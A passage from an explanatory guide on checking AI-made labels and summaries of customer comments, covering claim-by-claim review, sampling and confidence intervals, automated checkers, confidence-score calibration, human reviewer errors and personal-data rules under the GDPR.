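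That collection is an extreme case. In the other three, the models agreed on a flag in 2%, 7% and 14% of the texts that people had passed, and the reviews confirmed between half and 89% of the flagged sentences. The 40% collection also contains many sentence fragments that are hard to judge. Still, it shows that an overall verdict can fail badly even on a two-sentence text.

A sentence that people have passed can also contain an unsupported claim. Zhang and colleagues split sentences from two other collections into about five claims each. All five models rejected at least one claim in 10% to 14% of the sentences that people had passed, and a manual review of 20 of these cases confirmed nine. In one, a chairman's "the ayes have it" had become "unanimous support". In another, the summary said a city would provide land for housing, when the source only recommended approving a housing plan. The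 kettle summary made a similar error when it turned an enquiry into a promise.

The retailer should therefore have its reviewers fill in the table of claims and pass a summary only if every claim has support. A summary with seven correct claims and one wrong one looks good, but an agent may act on the wrong one.

### Turning a claim about the column into a count

Summaries of a whole column need a different method, because no single comment can support a claim like "Most customers complain about delivery." To check it, the retailer has to work out whether more than 50% of comments complain about delivery.

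Suppose someone reads 100 randomly drawn comments and finds 31 complaints about delivery. Wilson's formula from the previous section gives a 95% interval of about 23% to 41%. The whole interval lies below 50%, so the claim fails.

If 46 of the 100 comments had contained a complaint, the interval would be about 37% to 56%, and the sample would not show whether the claim was true. You would need about 600 comments to distinguish a true share of 46% from 50%.

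The retailer should choose the sample size before it starts. If it recalculates the 95% interval after each batch and stops as soon as the interval no longer includes 50%, it will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the peeking problem. For example, if the true share is exactly 50% and the retailer checks after every 100 comments up to 500, the chance that at least one of the five intervals excludes 50% is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single check.

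Vague words need a threshold too. Lee and colleagues, who built the checking system EVERGREEN, took "common" to mean at least 10% when they tested claims about reviews. By that standard, "Complaints about delivery are common" passes, since even the bottom of the interval is 23%. The retailer should set such thresholds before counting.

A random sample could easily miss a rare report, so the retailer should check claims such as "No customer reported an injury" by looking for a counterexample, both in the labelled column and with a keyword search.

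### Checking claims with database queries

EVERGREEN automates this for summaries like those from Snowflake's AI_AGG. It works in five steps.

1. **Split.** A language model breaks the summary into claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone, replacing words such as "they" with names.
2. **Translate.** The model turns each claim into a database query. For "Most customers complain about delivery", the query labels each comment yes or no for a delivery complaint, calculates the share of yes labels and compares it with 50%.
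3. **Run.** A language model reads the comments one at a time and supplies the labels. The database does all the counting, grouping and ranking.
4. **Stop early.** The system stops reading once the answer is settled.
5. **Cite.** It returns a verdict with comments that justify it.

The fourth step saves most of the money. For "Some customers received the wrong lamp", the system sorts the comments so that the likeliest ones come first, and stops at the first match. For a count, it keeps track of what is still possible. If it has read s of n comments and c of them match, the final count must lie between

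c and c + (n − s).

Suppose a check of 6,000 of the retailer's 10,000 comments has found 900 delivery complaints. Even if the remaining 4,000 were all delivery complaints, the total would be 4,900, which is less than half, so the claim that "most" comments are delivery complaints must be false.

The system can often stop much sooner by reading the comments in random order and estimating the share as it goes. Checking the estimate after each comment would normally inflate the error rate (the peeking problem), so the system uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that, 95% of the time, every one of them contains the true share.

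Lee and colleagues tested EVERGREEN on 32 claims, half of them false, about six sets of restaurant reviews and customer-support conversations. Each set contained about 1,200 to 3,200 texts. The F1 scores below measure how well each method found the false claims.

| Method | Model that read the texts | F1 | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVERGREEN | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $5.05 |
| EVERGREEN | Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | $0.18 |
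| A model writes and runs its own checking program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | $1.29 |
| A model reads as many texts as fit in one call | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 | $0.95 |
| A model searches for relevant texts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | $2.84 |

With Claude Opus, EVERGREEN caught all 16 false claims and wrongly rejected two true ones. The simplest alternative failed when the evidence was in texts that didn't fit in the call. The searching model found relevant texts but estimated quantities from only the ones it had read. The program-writing model, the best outside method, sometimes labelled only a sample and got the share wrong.

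EVERGREEN's remaining mistakes came from wrong labels on individual texts. Such errors matter most for exact counts, close rankings and claims that something never happened. In one trial, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read all 1,609 reviews of a restaurant and wrongly labelled one as mentioning vegan options, which was enough to reject a true claim that none did. A person should always read the comment that supposedly disproves a "no customer" claim.

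The gap between 0.94 and 0.83 is about three claims out of 32, so it is less certain than it looks. The reference answers also came from handwritten queries of the same design, and three stronger models voted on each label. One of the researchers checked 104 of those labels without seeing the models' answers and agreed with 98% of them. The labels are therefore probably sound, but the test couldn't reveal a flaw in the query design.

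Checking a ten-claim summary would cost about $50 with Claude Opus and under $2 with Qwen3-VL. A retailer that has already labelled its column can check most claims with a formula, and needs a model only for topics its categories don't cover.

### What automatic checkers catch and miss

The retailer may also want software to check thousands of ticket summaries that nobody has time to read. It could use a trained detector, a small model that has learned from labelled examples to judge whether a text supports a claim. It could also prompt a second general-purpose model to do the same check.

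*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic checkers on four collections of summaries that people had already checked. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good summaries a checker passes and the share of bad ones it catches, so guessing scores 50%. An open version of Vectara's detector averaged 66% when it judged whole summaries, and the best judge, GPT-4o, averaged 77%. No method reached 70% on a collection chosen because earlier checkers had disagreed about it. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, so they had no obvious reason to make its detector look weak.

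Newer checkers do better. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a small detector that averaged a macro-F1 of 0.86 across 12 tests, about the same as GPT-5.2. Checking 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents with the detector and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The detector also explains each verdict, which helps a reviewer find the error. The tests left out ambiguous and mislabelled examples, so both models would probably do worse on real tickets. Splitting the claims further changed no checker's average by more than half a percentage point, so splitting helps people more than it helps these tools.

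Tamber and colleagues also built **FaithJudge**, a judge that is given other summaries of the same article, with the errors people had marked in them. On the difficult collection, this raised the best balanced accuracy from 69% to 84%, but it still missed 74 of 396 bad summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones.

If a checker with those error rates examined 1,000 of the retailer's summaries, 100 of them bad, it would flag about 81 of the bad ones and 120 of the good ones. Staff could read those 201 summaries instead of all 1,000, but they would miss about 19 bad ones.

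The retailer can't use FaithJudge on new tickets, because nobody has marked errors in other summaries of them. It could use the method on a fixed set of 50 tickets that it summarises again whenever it changes the model or instruction.

Model judges tend to be too lenient when checking claims against sources. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model judge agreed only 69% of the time on whether cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers had not. Some of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret, and excluding that system raised agreement to 75%.

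A checker's high published score may partly reflect leniency. These tests often use people's overall verdicts as reference labels, so a checker that forgives one bad sentence can score higher than a strict one. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people instead re-examine the cases where a model disagrees with the recorded label. The retailer can do the same when its checker and its reviewer disagree.

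**Claims lost in splitting.** A checker that splits a summary into claims may drop some before checking them. *GANDR* (2026), a tool that audits legal answers, flagged 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained readers questioned, and 80% of its flags were justified. But the readers worked from the tool's own list of claims, so these figures leave out any claims it had dropped. The tool and the readers chose the same one of four verdicts only 46% of the time, so its flags were more reliable for locating problems than for identifying what was wrong.

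**Omissions.** None of these checks would detect that the kettle summary leaves out the wet plug. Tamber and colleagues point out that a model could avoid all fabrication by copying the whole article. The retailer needs a separate check that starts from the ticket and looks for anything important the summary leaves out.

### When two checkers share a blind spot

In practice, different checkers' mistakes are closely related, so two checkers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss more than the 4% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

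Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which closely resembles checking a claim against a passage. The number of independent votes in such a panel is roughly

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the panel.

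People disagree about many of the sentences, so some of these errors reflect ambiguity. But newer and more accurate models share mistakes on other tasks too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

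Buying the second checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but among the newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as closely correlated between developers (0.42) as within one (0.40). Adding weaker models to the panel made the errors more independent, but the three strong models alone were still slightly more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different type of automatic judge.

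Adding a rule-based checker can improve error detection more than adding another model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test with errors deliberately inserted into the work of medical AI agents. A majority vote of model judges caught 87% of the errors and a rule-based checker 71%, but together they caught 97%.

The retailer can write similar rules with ordinary formulas. One could flag any number in a summary that doesn't appear in the ticket, which would catch "three times" in the kettle summary if the rule also covered numbers written as words. Another could flag any ticket that mentions a plug, smoke or heat when its summary doesn't, which would catch the omission that the models can't detect.

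### What a clickable citation proves

Many tools put a link to the source passage after each sentence of a summary. A working link proves that the passage exists and saves the reader from searching for it, but the passage may not support the sentence.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked the citations AI agents gave when answering biomedical research questions. Nearly all the cited papers were real, but one model judge estimated that 11% of those citations didn't support the claim, and another estimated 16%. For the worst agent, both estimates were above half. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the full papers.

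A link doesn't even show where the sentence came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separate from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. In the earlier lamp example, a model could therefore invent the two-year guarantee and link to a message that only mentions a guarantee.

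The retailer can ask for an exact quotation with each link, then run a simple text search to check whether the words are in the ticket. A person still has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim, but that takes seconds when the two are side by side.

In a summary of a whole column, a link to one comment can only verify a claim that some customers said something. Three links after "Most customers complain about delivery" prove only that three customers complained. No comment can prove "No customer reported an injury", so the tool can support that claim only with a record showing that it read every row.

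EVERGREEN's citations come from the labels behind its verdict, so they show how it reached the answer. But about 6% of the texts it cited with Claude Opus 4.6, and about 18% with Claude Haiku 4.5, didn't show what it cited them for.

### How far a clean sample goes

Suppose someone checks 60 randomly chosen ticket summaries claim by claim and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be close to 5%. If 5% of all the retailer's summaries were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be

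0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%,

which is unlikely but possible. The 3/n limit given earlier for urgent comments, known as the rule of three, comes from the same calculation. The chance that n random checks find no errors is roughly e^(−np), where p is the true rate, and this falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

A 5% error rate would mean 500 faulty summaries across 10,000 tickets. The retailer would need 300 checks with no errors to lower the upper limit on that rate to 1%. One error among the 60 checks would raise the limit to about 8%.

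The sample size is the 60 summaries, even if they contain 480 claims, because errors tend to cluster in difficult tickets and so the claims aren't independent checks. The rule also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only four in five, the limit after 60 clean summaries is 3 ÷ (60 × 0.8), or about 6%.

A clean result also applies only to the mix of tickets sampled. If five of the 60 tickets had more than ten messages, the error rate for long tickets could still be as high as 45%. Summaries of long and complicated texts contain more errors, so the retailer should draw a separate random sample of long and complicated tickets.

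## Using confidence scores and human readers to catch errors

Checking a random sample shows roughly how many labels are wrong but leaves nearly all the errors in place. To correct them, staff need to know which of the 10,000 comments to read. A confidence score is a number that should show how likely a label is to be right. If wrong labels tend to have lower scores, staff can read the low-scoring comments and skip the rest. But the scores often don't separate right labels from wrong ones well enough, and readers often miss errors in the labels they check.

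### Three ways to get a score

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a percentage, or a phrase such as "very confident", along with the label. This works in any tool, including a spreadsheet. But the model may write "95%" only because numbers like that usually follow an answer, so the score may not reflect how likely the label is to be correct.

Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model the same question several times with some randomness switched on. If eight of ten answers are "negative", the label is "negative" and the confidence score is 80%. Asking ten times costs ten times as much as asking once.

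The third way is to use the highest probability the model computes for any of the allowed labels, as described in the section on labelling, as the confidence score. In a variant called P(True), the model is shown its own label and asked whether it is true or false, and the probability of "true" is the score.

Spreadsheet users usually can't see these probabilities, because a formula returns only text. Developers may not see them either, because companies often withhold them for their leading commercial models (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *ConfidenceBench*, 2026). A retailer that wants them may need to run an open model itself or pay for a classification service that returns them.

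### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the labels with that score are right, so that nine in ten labels scored at 90% are correct. It discriminates if right labels tend to score higher than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

Suppose the retailer's tool is right on 91% of comments and gives every label a score of 91%. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide which comments to read. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a constant score like this to show why calibration alone isn't enough.

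If the tool gave every correct label a score of 99% and every wrong one 98%, staff could sort by score and find all the errors at the bottom. But anyone who took the 98% literally would expect nearly all of those labels to be correct, when none are.

A model's confidence scores can be badly calibrated and still help a little to separate its successes from its failures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimated chance of settling each one averaged 62%, but it settled only about 10% of them. Still, more often than not, it gave a higher chance to a conjecture it went on to settle than to one it didn't.

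Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score that always ranks right labels above wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5. For example, if three right labels score 95, 90 and 70 and two wrong ones score 80 and 60, the right label scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

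A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups labels by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share that are right in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The retailer can calculate it from the 400 hand-labelled comments in the last worked example, 36 of which the tool got wrong. Suppose the scores look like this:

| Group | Comments | Average score | Wrong labels | Share right |
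|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain fifth | 80 | 88% | 18 | 77.5% |
| Next | 120 | 95% | 10 | 91.7% |
| Most certain half | 200 | 99% | 8 | 96% |

The expected calibration error is about 4.6 percentage points. The retailer can mostly fix this by replacing each score with the share of correct answers in its group, so that 88% becomes 77.5%. Calibration matters when a decision depends on an exact probability, like the 0.7% cost threshold for reading a possibly urgent comment. But the least certain comments still rank lowest after the replacement, so it doesn't help staff find more errors. Poor discrimination is much harder to fix and usually requires a different kind of score.

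### How well the scores find errors

In November 2026, Cook and Song compared the methods on eleven open models and five text datasets. The tasks included sorting banking queries, checking facts and judging the sentiment of film reviews, with 3 to 151 possible labels. The averages below leave out two small Llama models.

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten repeated answers | 0.57 | 25 points |
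| Stated percentage, given before the label | 0.62 | 22 points |
| Stated percentage, given after the label | 0.66 | 21 points |
| Stated in words, after the label | 0.64 | 15 points |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 23 points |
| Label probabilities | 0.76 | 22 points |

Methods that calculated label probabilities mostly had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, while stated confidence and repeated answers had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66. Asking the model for words such as "very confident" gave the best calibration, but it had only five options, so many right and wrong labels received the same confidence score. A retailer that chose its method by calibration alone would get a worse list of comments to check.

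Repeated answers probably did badly because models tend to repeat their mistakes. This may not hold for every model or task. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence and repeated answers had similar calibration errors of about 4 points, but repeated answers did more than twice as well on a measure of how well they separate easy questions from hard ones. Cook and Song also tried only one randomness setting and one prompt for each combination of method and dataset. The retailer can try both methods on its hand-labelled comments before paying for ten runs on the full column.

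Stated confidence is also much more reliable in some commercial models than in others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 of them 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without special access, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than guessing.

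These questions are very different from customer comments, but the results show that a low-cost model may be unsuitable for stating its own confidence. More capable models can also be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on answering questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90–100% confidence in almost all its answers. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but only about 82% were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy. Its answers in the same range averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% were right, though the match was worse when the evidence was buried (93.5% confidence, 88.9% right).

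If a tool gives 9,000 of the retailer's 10,000 labels the same score of 98%, sorting by score won't identify the 2,000 least certain labels. The retailer should look at the spread of scores before planning a review around them.

### Sending the least certain labels to people

The hand-labelled sample suggests that about 900 of the 10,000 labels are wrong and that the least certain fifth contains half of them. Reviewing that fifth, at the 20 seconds a comment assumed earlier, would look like this:

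| Comments | Wrong labels | Share wrong | Reading time | Time per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 least certain | 450 | 22.5% | 11 hours | 1.5 minutes |
| 8,000 others | 450 | 5.6% | 44 hours | 6 minutes |

If staff correct every error in the first group, 450 errors remain, all among the 8,000 labels nobody has checked. The error rate for the whole column falls from 9% to 4.5%. If staff had read 2,000 comments at random instead, they would have corrected only about 180 errors.

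If the scores of right and wrong labels follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.75 puts roughly half the errors in the least certain fifth. At 0.60, which is more typical of stated confidence, people reading that fifth would find only about 270 errors. The retailer's estimate is also rough, because its sample contained only 36 errors, 18 of them in the least certain fifth. The true share of errors in that fifth could be from about 34% to 66%.

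Correcting half the errors may not improve the reported negative share. In the sample, 24 false alarms and 12 misses raised that share from 20% to 23%. If the 18 errors in the least certain fifth are nine false alarms and nine misses, correcting them leaves 15 false alarms and three misses, and the negative share stays at 23%. Reviewing uncertain labels helps the customers whose complaints staff find, but the retailer still has to correct the managers' percentage using the random sample, and must recalculate that correction using the reviewed labels.

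The remaining errors have high scores, as some kinds of error nearly always do. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Its creators had never specified the boundaries between some categories, which led to frequent errors in the same direction. Models trained on the labels repeated these errors with high confidence. Similarly, if the retailer doesn't explain in the prompt how to label a fault reported without emotion, the tool might mark hundreds of reports of broken earbuds as "neutral" with high confidence, and none of them would reach the review queue.

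Training a smaller model on a larger model's labels can increase the share of errors it makes with high confidence. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%. For classifiers trained on language models' labels, the share was 11% to 30% with one labelling model and 21% to 39% with another. Some of these classifiers made fewer errors overall, but a smaller share of their errors would have reached a queue for low-confidence results.

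The retailer should therefore also read a random sample of the confident labels. In a sample of 200 from the 8,000, it should expect about 11 errors. If it finds 25, the confidence score is missing many more errors than expected.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a small example of this two-part check on clinical trial documents. Reviewers confirmed 35 of the model's 40 least confident answers and all 24 answers randomly selected from the rest. A useful confidence score should produce this pattern, but a sample of 24 is too small to rule out an error rate of about 12% among the rest, close to the rate among the least confident 40.

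For tickets that arrive continuously, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, give a procedure that adjusts the review threshold automatically. The user chooses α, the share of the tool's errors that may escape review. People check every label that scores below the threshold, plus a random share γ of those above it. Each error they find moves the threshold:

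- An error below the threshold lowers it by η × α.
- An error in a random check above the threshold raises it by η × (1 − γ − α) ÷ γ.

η controls how far the threshold moves at each step. With α = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, an error below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.2 percentage points, and an error found in a random check raises it by 7 percentage points. The increase is larger because for each error found in a random check, about nine others go unread.

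Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of escaped errors stays within (1/η + 1/γ) ÷ n of the target, where n is the expected number of errors. For the retailer's 900 errors, that is about 12 percentage points, which is too loose to be much use for a single quarter. For 9,000 errors it would be about 1.2 points, so the method suits a busy ticket queue better. The guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are, because with bad scores people just have to read more. But it holds only if reviewers correct every error they read.

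### Sending hard comments to a stronger model

A cascade sends uncertain rows to a stronger model instead of a person. Snowflake's *Smarter AI Queries* (2026) gives an example in which a small model estimates how likely each of three rows is to match a condition. The small model accepts the row at 92% and rejects the one at 8%, and a large model decides on the one at 55%. Snowflake's system sets the cut-offs for accepting and rejecting rows while the query runs, by comparing the small model's scores with the large model's answers.

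Snowflake advertises "95%+ accuracy across every data set tested" for this method. The research paper behind that figure, *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* by Liskowski and Schmaus (2026), shows that it comes with several conditions:

- The measure is F1, not accuracy, and the 95% applies to each method's best settings.
- The large model's answers served as the reference labels. If both models were wrong about a row, it counted as correct.
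- Every task was a yes-or-no question, so the results don't cover five-point sentiment scales.
- To reach an F1 of 0.95, the more economical of the two methods had to send between 17% and 68% of rows to the large model, depending on the data.

The share of rows sent to the large model was 21% for one sentiment collection but 68% for a set of film reviews, where the small model marked nearly everything as positive. When the method was limited to sending 20% of those film reviews, its F1 was only 0.69. The two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, are old, so a newer pair might need to send fewer rows.

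The other method lets users set minimum levels of precision and recall. In the tests, Liskowski and Schmaus allowed up to a 20% chance of missing each target. On the sentiment collection, the method met both targets in 89% of runs. It also measures precision and recall against the large model's answers rather than human labels.

A cascade can therefore match the large model closely and still be wrong about many of the retailer's customers. Suppose the large model alone would mislabel 900 of 10,000 comments, and the cascade gives the same yes-or-no label as the large model on 97% of the 10,000. Each of the 300 differences either adds an error or removes one, so the cascade makes between 600 and 1,200 errors, and the retailer can only find the actual number by using human labels.

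A retailer without such a system can still relabel its 2,000 least certain comments with a better model. If that model gets 85% of them right, 300 would be wrong instead of 450, and the column would contain 750 errors instead of 900. This would cost much less than paying staff to read the comments for 11 hours, but staff who corrected every error would remove 450 errors rather than 150. Neither approach would correct the other 450 errors, which are in comments the first model labelled with more confidence.

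### Why human readers miss errors

The routing example assumes that people correct all 450 errors in the queue. If they catch only four in five, 90 remain there, and the whole column has 540 errors instead of 450. They may also change some of the 1,550 correct labels in the queue. If they change 5% of them, they add about 78 errors.

Readers may miss errors partly because fluent text influences them more than they realise. In *First Impressions* (2026), people saw AI summaries alongside customer reviews. They said they trusted the reviews more, and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as they ranked it stronger, and it often swayed people who had called it unhelpful. These readers were already sceptical, so a banner warning that AI can make mistakes may do little.

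Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports an experiment in which people who read positive AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. The experiment didn't test whether people can spot errors, but it suggests that a manager who reads only a summary may decide differently from one who reads the comments.

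*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested whether a wrong summary can change what people remember of an event they saw, which would make them less reliable as reviewers of that summary. Participants watched a short animated video of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign (the American "give way") in the other. One to two days later, participants read a summary that named either the right sign or the other one, then answered 12 two-choice questions.

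SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an analysis of 328 people. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. People who had forgotten the sign and guessed would have been right about half the time, so the misleading summary had given some of them a false memory. They hadn't forgotten the whole video, since 96.6% correctly remembered whether it was day or night.

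*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that neither being told an AI had written the summary nor distrusting AI protected participants from its errors. A summary attributed to a person misled them just as often. SmarterArticles traces the design to a 1978 experiment that used the same two signs and found a similar effect.

The researchers planted the wrong sign, so the memory test doesn't show how often ordinary AI errors mislead people. In a separate part of the study, they asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the two videos, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. That result is weak evidence about the error rate on written tickets, because it comes from two short animations and one prompt, and summarising video is a different task from summarising text.

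But reading a text may not protect people's memory of it. A column in the Deccan Herald describes earlier experiments in which dishonest AI summaries gave people false memories of a story they had read.

The retailer's agents often approve summaries of calls they took themselves. If a customer asked for a repair but the summary lists a refund, the agent may read it and misremember the request as a refund. Asking agents whether a summary matches their memory is therefore a weak check. They need to compare the summary with the transcript or recording.

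Checking summaries can take more time than they save. Suppose a summary saves an agent two minutes and a careful check takes four. Checking every summary would lose two minutes per ticket. Checking a random quarter would take one minute per ticket on average, leaving a saving of one minute. But three-quarters of the summaries would reach agents unchecked, so random checks suit low-risk tickets better than ones that mention injury or smoke.

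### Reviews that catch more errors

The most useful change is for reviewers to label each comment before they see the tool's answer, as staff did with the hand-labelled sample. The form can show the comment alone, save the reviewer's label, and then reveal the tool's. If the two differ, a second person decides without knowing which label came from the tool. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but a click doesn't show that anyone read the comment.

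Agents can do something similar with calls. Straight after a call, before opening the summary, they write down what the customer asked for and what they themselves promised, so the note can't contain an error picked up from the summary. *First Impressions* suggests a related remedy, prompting readers to think about how a summary has affected their judgement, but its evidence is of the problem, and it doesn't test the prompt.

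The retailer should also mix the 200 random high-confidence comments into the queue of 2,000 without marking them. Reviewers may change labels too readily if they know every comment in the queue is suspect, and may skim a batch they know is high-confidence. Mixing the comments avoids both problems, and the retailer can separate the results afterwards.

To find out how many errors reviewers miss, the retailer can add known errors to the review queue. The hand-labelled comments are a good source because the tool made real mistakes on them. Suppose the retailer gives 40 of these mislabelled comments to staff who haven't seen them and, as usual, shows the tool's label after each reviewer has chosen one. If the final labels are right for 32 of the 40, the review catches about 80% of errors, though with so few examples the true rate could be from 65% to 90%.

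The retailer can also use this result to estimate how many errors remain in the queue. If staff correct 360 other errors and catch 80% of them, the queue originally held about 450 (360 ÷ 0.8), and about 90 remain. At a catch rate of 65%, about 194 would remain, and at 90%, 40 would. Invented mistakes such as "I love this lamp" marked negative would inflate the catch rate, because anyone would spot them. The retailer should use the tool's real mistakes, including some from confident labels, and remove the extra rows before it counts anything.

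## Personal data, planted instructions and changing models in regular use

Once the labels and the review queue work, the retailer will probably want to run the tool on every new comment. It first has to decide how to handle personal details in the comments, check which uses the law restricts, and limit the damage if a comment contains instructions aimed at the model. It also needs a way to tell whether a change in the results comes from its customers or from a change in the model.

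### Personal details in the comments

A box marked "Any other comments?" collects personal information the retailer never asked for. One customer explains a late return by describing her chemotherapy, and another accuses a named driver of stealing a parcel. Staff write similar things in call notes. The French data-protection regulator had issued several formal notices and warnings about misuse of free-comment fields by 2019, according to Fasken's *Comments regarding customers or users* (2019).

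The GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, and the UK's version of it cover information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Deleting names is often not enough to make text anonymous, because other details can still identify someone. Draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives the example of a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, so the combination identifies that person. In the retailer's data, "the left-handed desk you delivered to the lighthouse" could identify a customer in the same way. If even one person in a dataset remains identifiable, the EDPB treats the whole dataset as containing personal data, so the retailer should assume that its column contains personal data.

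The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026), so details may change. The basic definition looks more stable, because EU governments want to keep it in the GDPR reforms they are negotiating, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

**Data minimisation** means using only the personal data a task needs. To label a comment, a model needs its text but not the customer's name, email address or order history. Google Sheets makes this fairly easy because its AI function can read only the cells the user passes to it. The retailer can also replace each customer number with a random code and store the key elsewhere, which still lets it count people as well as comments.

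A program can replace names, addresses and phone numbers in the comments before the model receives them. The retailer should test the program on the hand-labelled sample. Suppose 40 of the 400 comments contain such details and the program removes them from 36. At those rates, about 1,000 of the 10,000 comments would contain such details, and about 100 would reach the model with them still there. The program also shouldn't remove too much. In "Your air purifier gave my daughter Ella asthma", it should replace "Ella" but leave "asthma", or the safety check will miss the allegation.

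**Supplier terms.** The EDPB gives the example of an online retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The agency works on the retailer's behalf, so the records are personal data for both, even if the agency couldn't identify anyone itself. An AI supplier that follows the retailer's instructions to label comments is probably in the same position. The retailer should find out whether the supplier trains models on the comments, how long it stores prompts and answers, who can read them and which other companies receive them. A clause forbidding the supplier to identify customers is useful, but the EDPB says contract terms should only supplement technical protections.

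The retailer should also update its privacy notice to tell customers about the supplier before it collects their comments. The EDPB describes a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that when an organisation collects data from people, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient couldn't identify them.

Users can easily leak data by accident through feedback buttons. Google warns that people may read the feedback users send about its Sheets function, and tells users to leave out personal and confidential information. A clerk who reports a bad label by pasting in the customer's comment goes against this advice.

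**Retention.** Regular use leaves copies of comments in exports, prompts, supplier logs and old workbooks, and each copy needs a deletion date. A label is also personal data if a code beside it can be traced to a customer. Deletion dates are harder to set for the comments the retailer keeps to test new models, because they stay useful for years. The retailer can rewrite these comments to remove identifying details while keeping the wording that makes them hard to label.

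### Summaries of a small team

Suppose the retailer also surveys its staff, and a warehouse manager receives this summary of eight answers: "The team is positive overall, but someone on the early shift who recently returned from an injury finds the new rota unfair." The summary contains no name, but the manager knows who complained from the mention of the shift and the injury.

Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) explains the EDPB's three tests of anonymity. The summary fails all three. Only one person on the early shift has returned from an injury, so the details single out one record. The manager can link that record to the sick-leave file and then infer what the person thinks of the rota. The EDPB lists colleagues among the people who might identify someone, because colleagues often have the extra information needed.

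Counts can identify people too, even when each chart looks safe by itself. If one chart shows that 9 of 40 warehouse staff gave negative answers, and another shows that 8 of the 39 on the day shift did, the only night worker must have given a negative answer.

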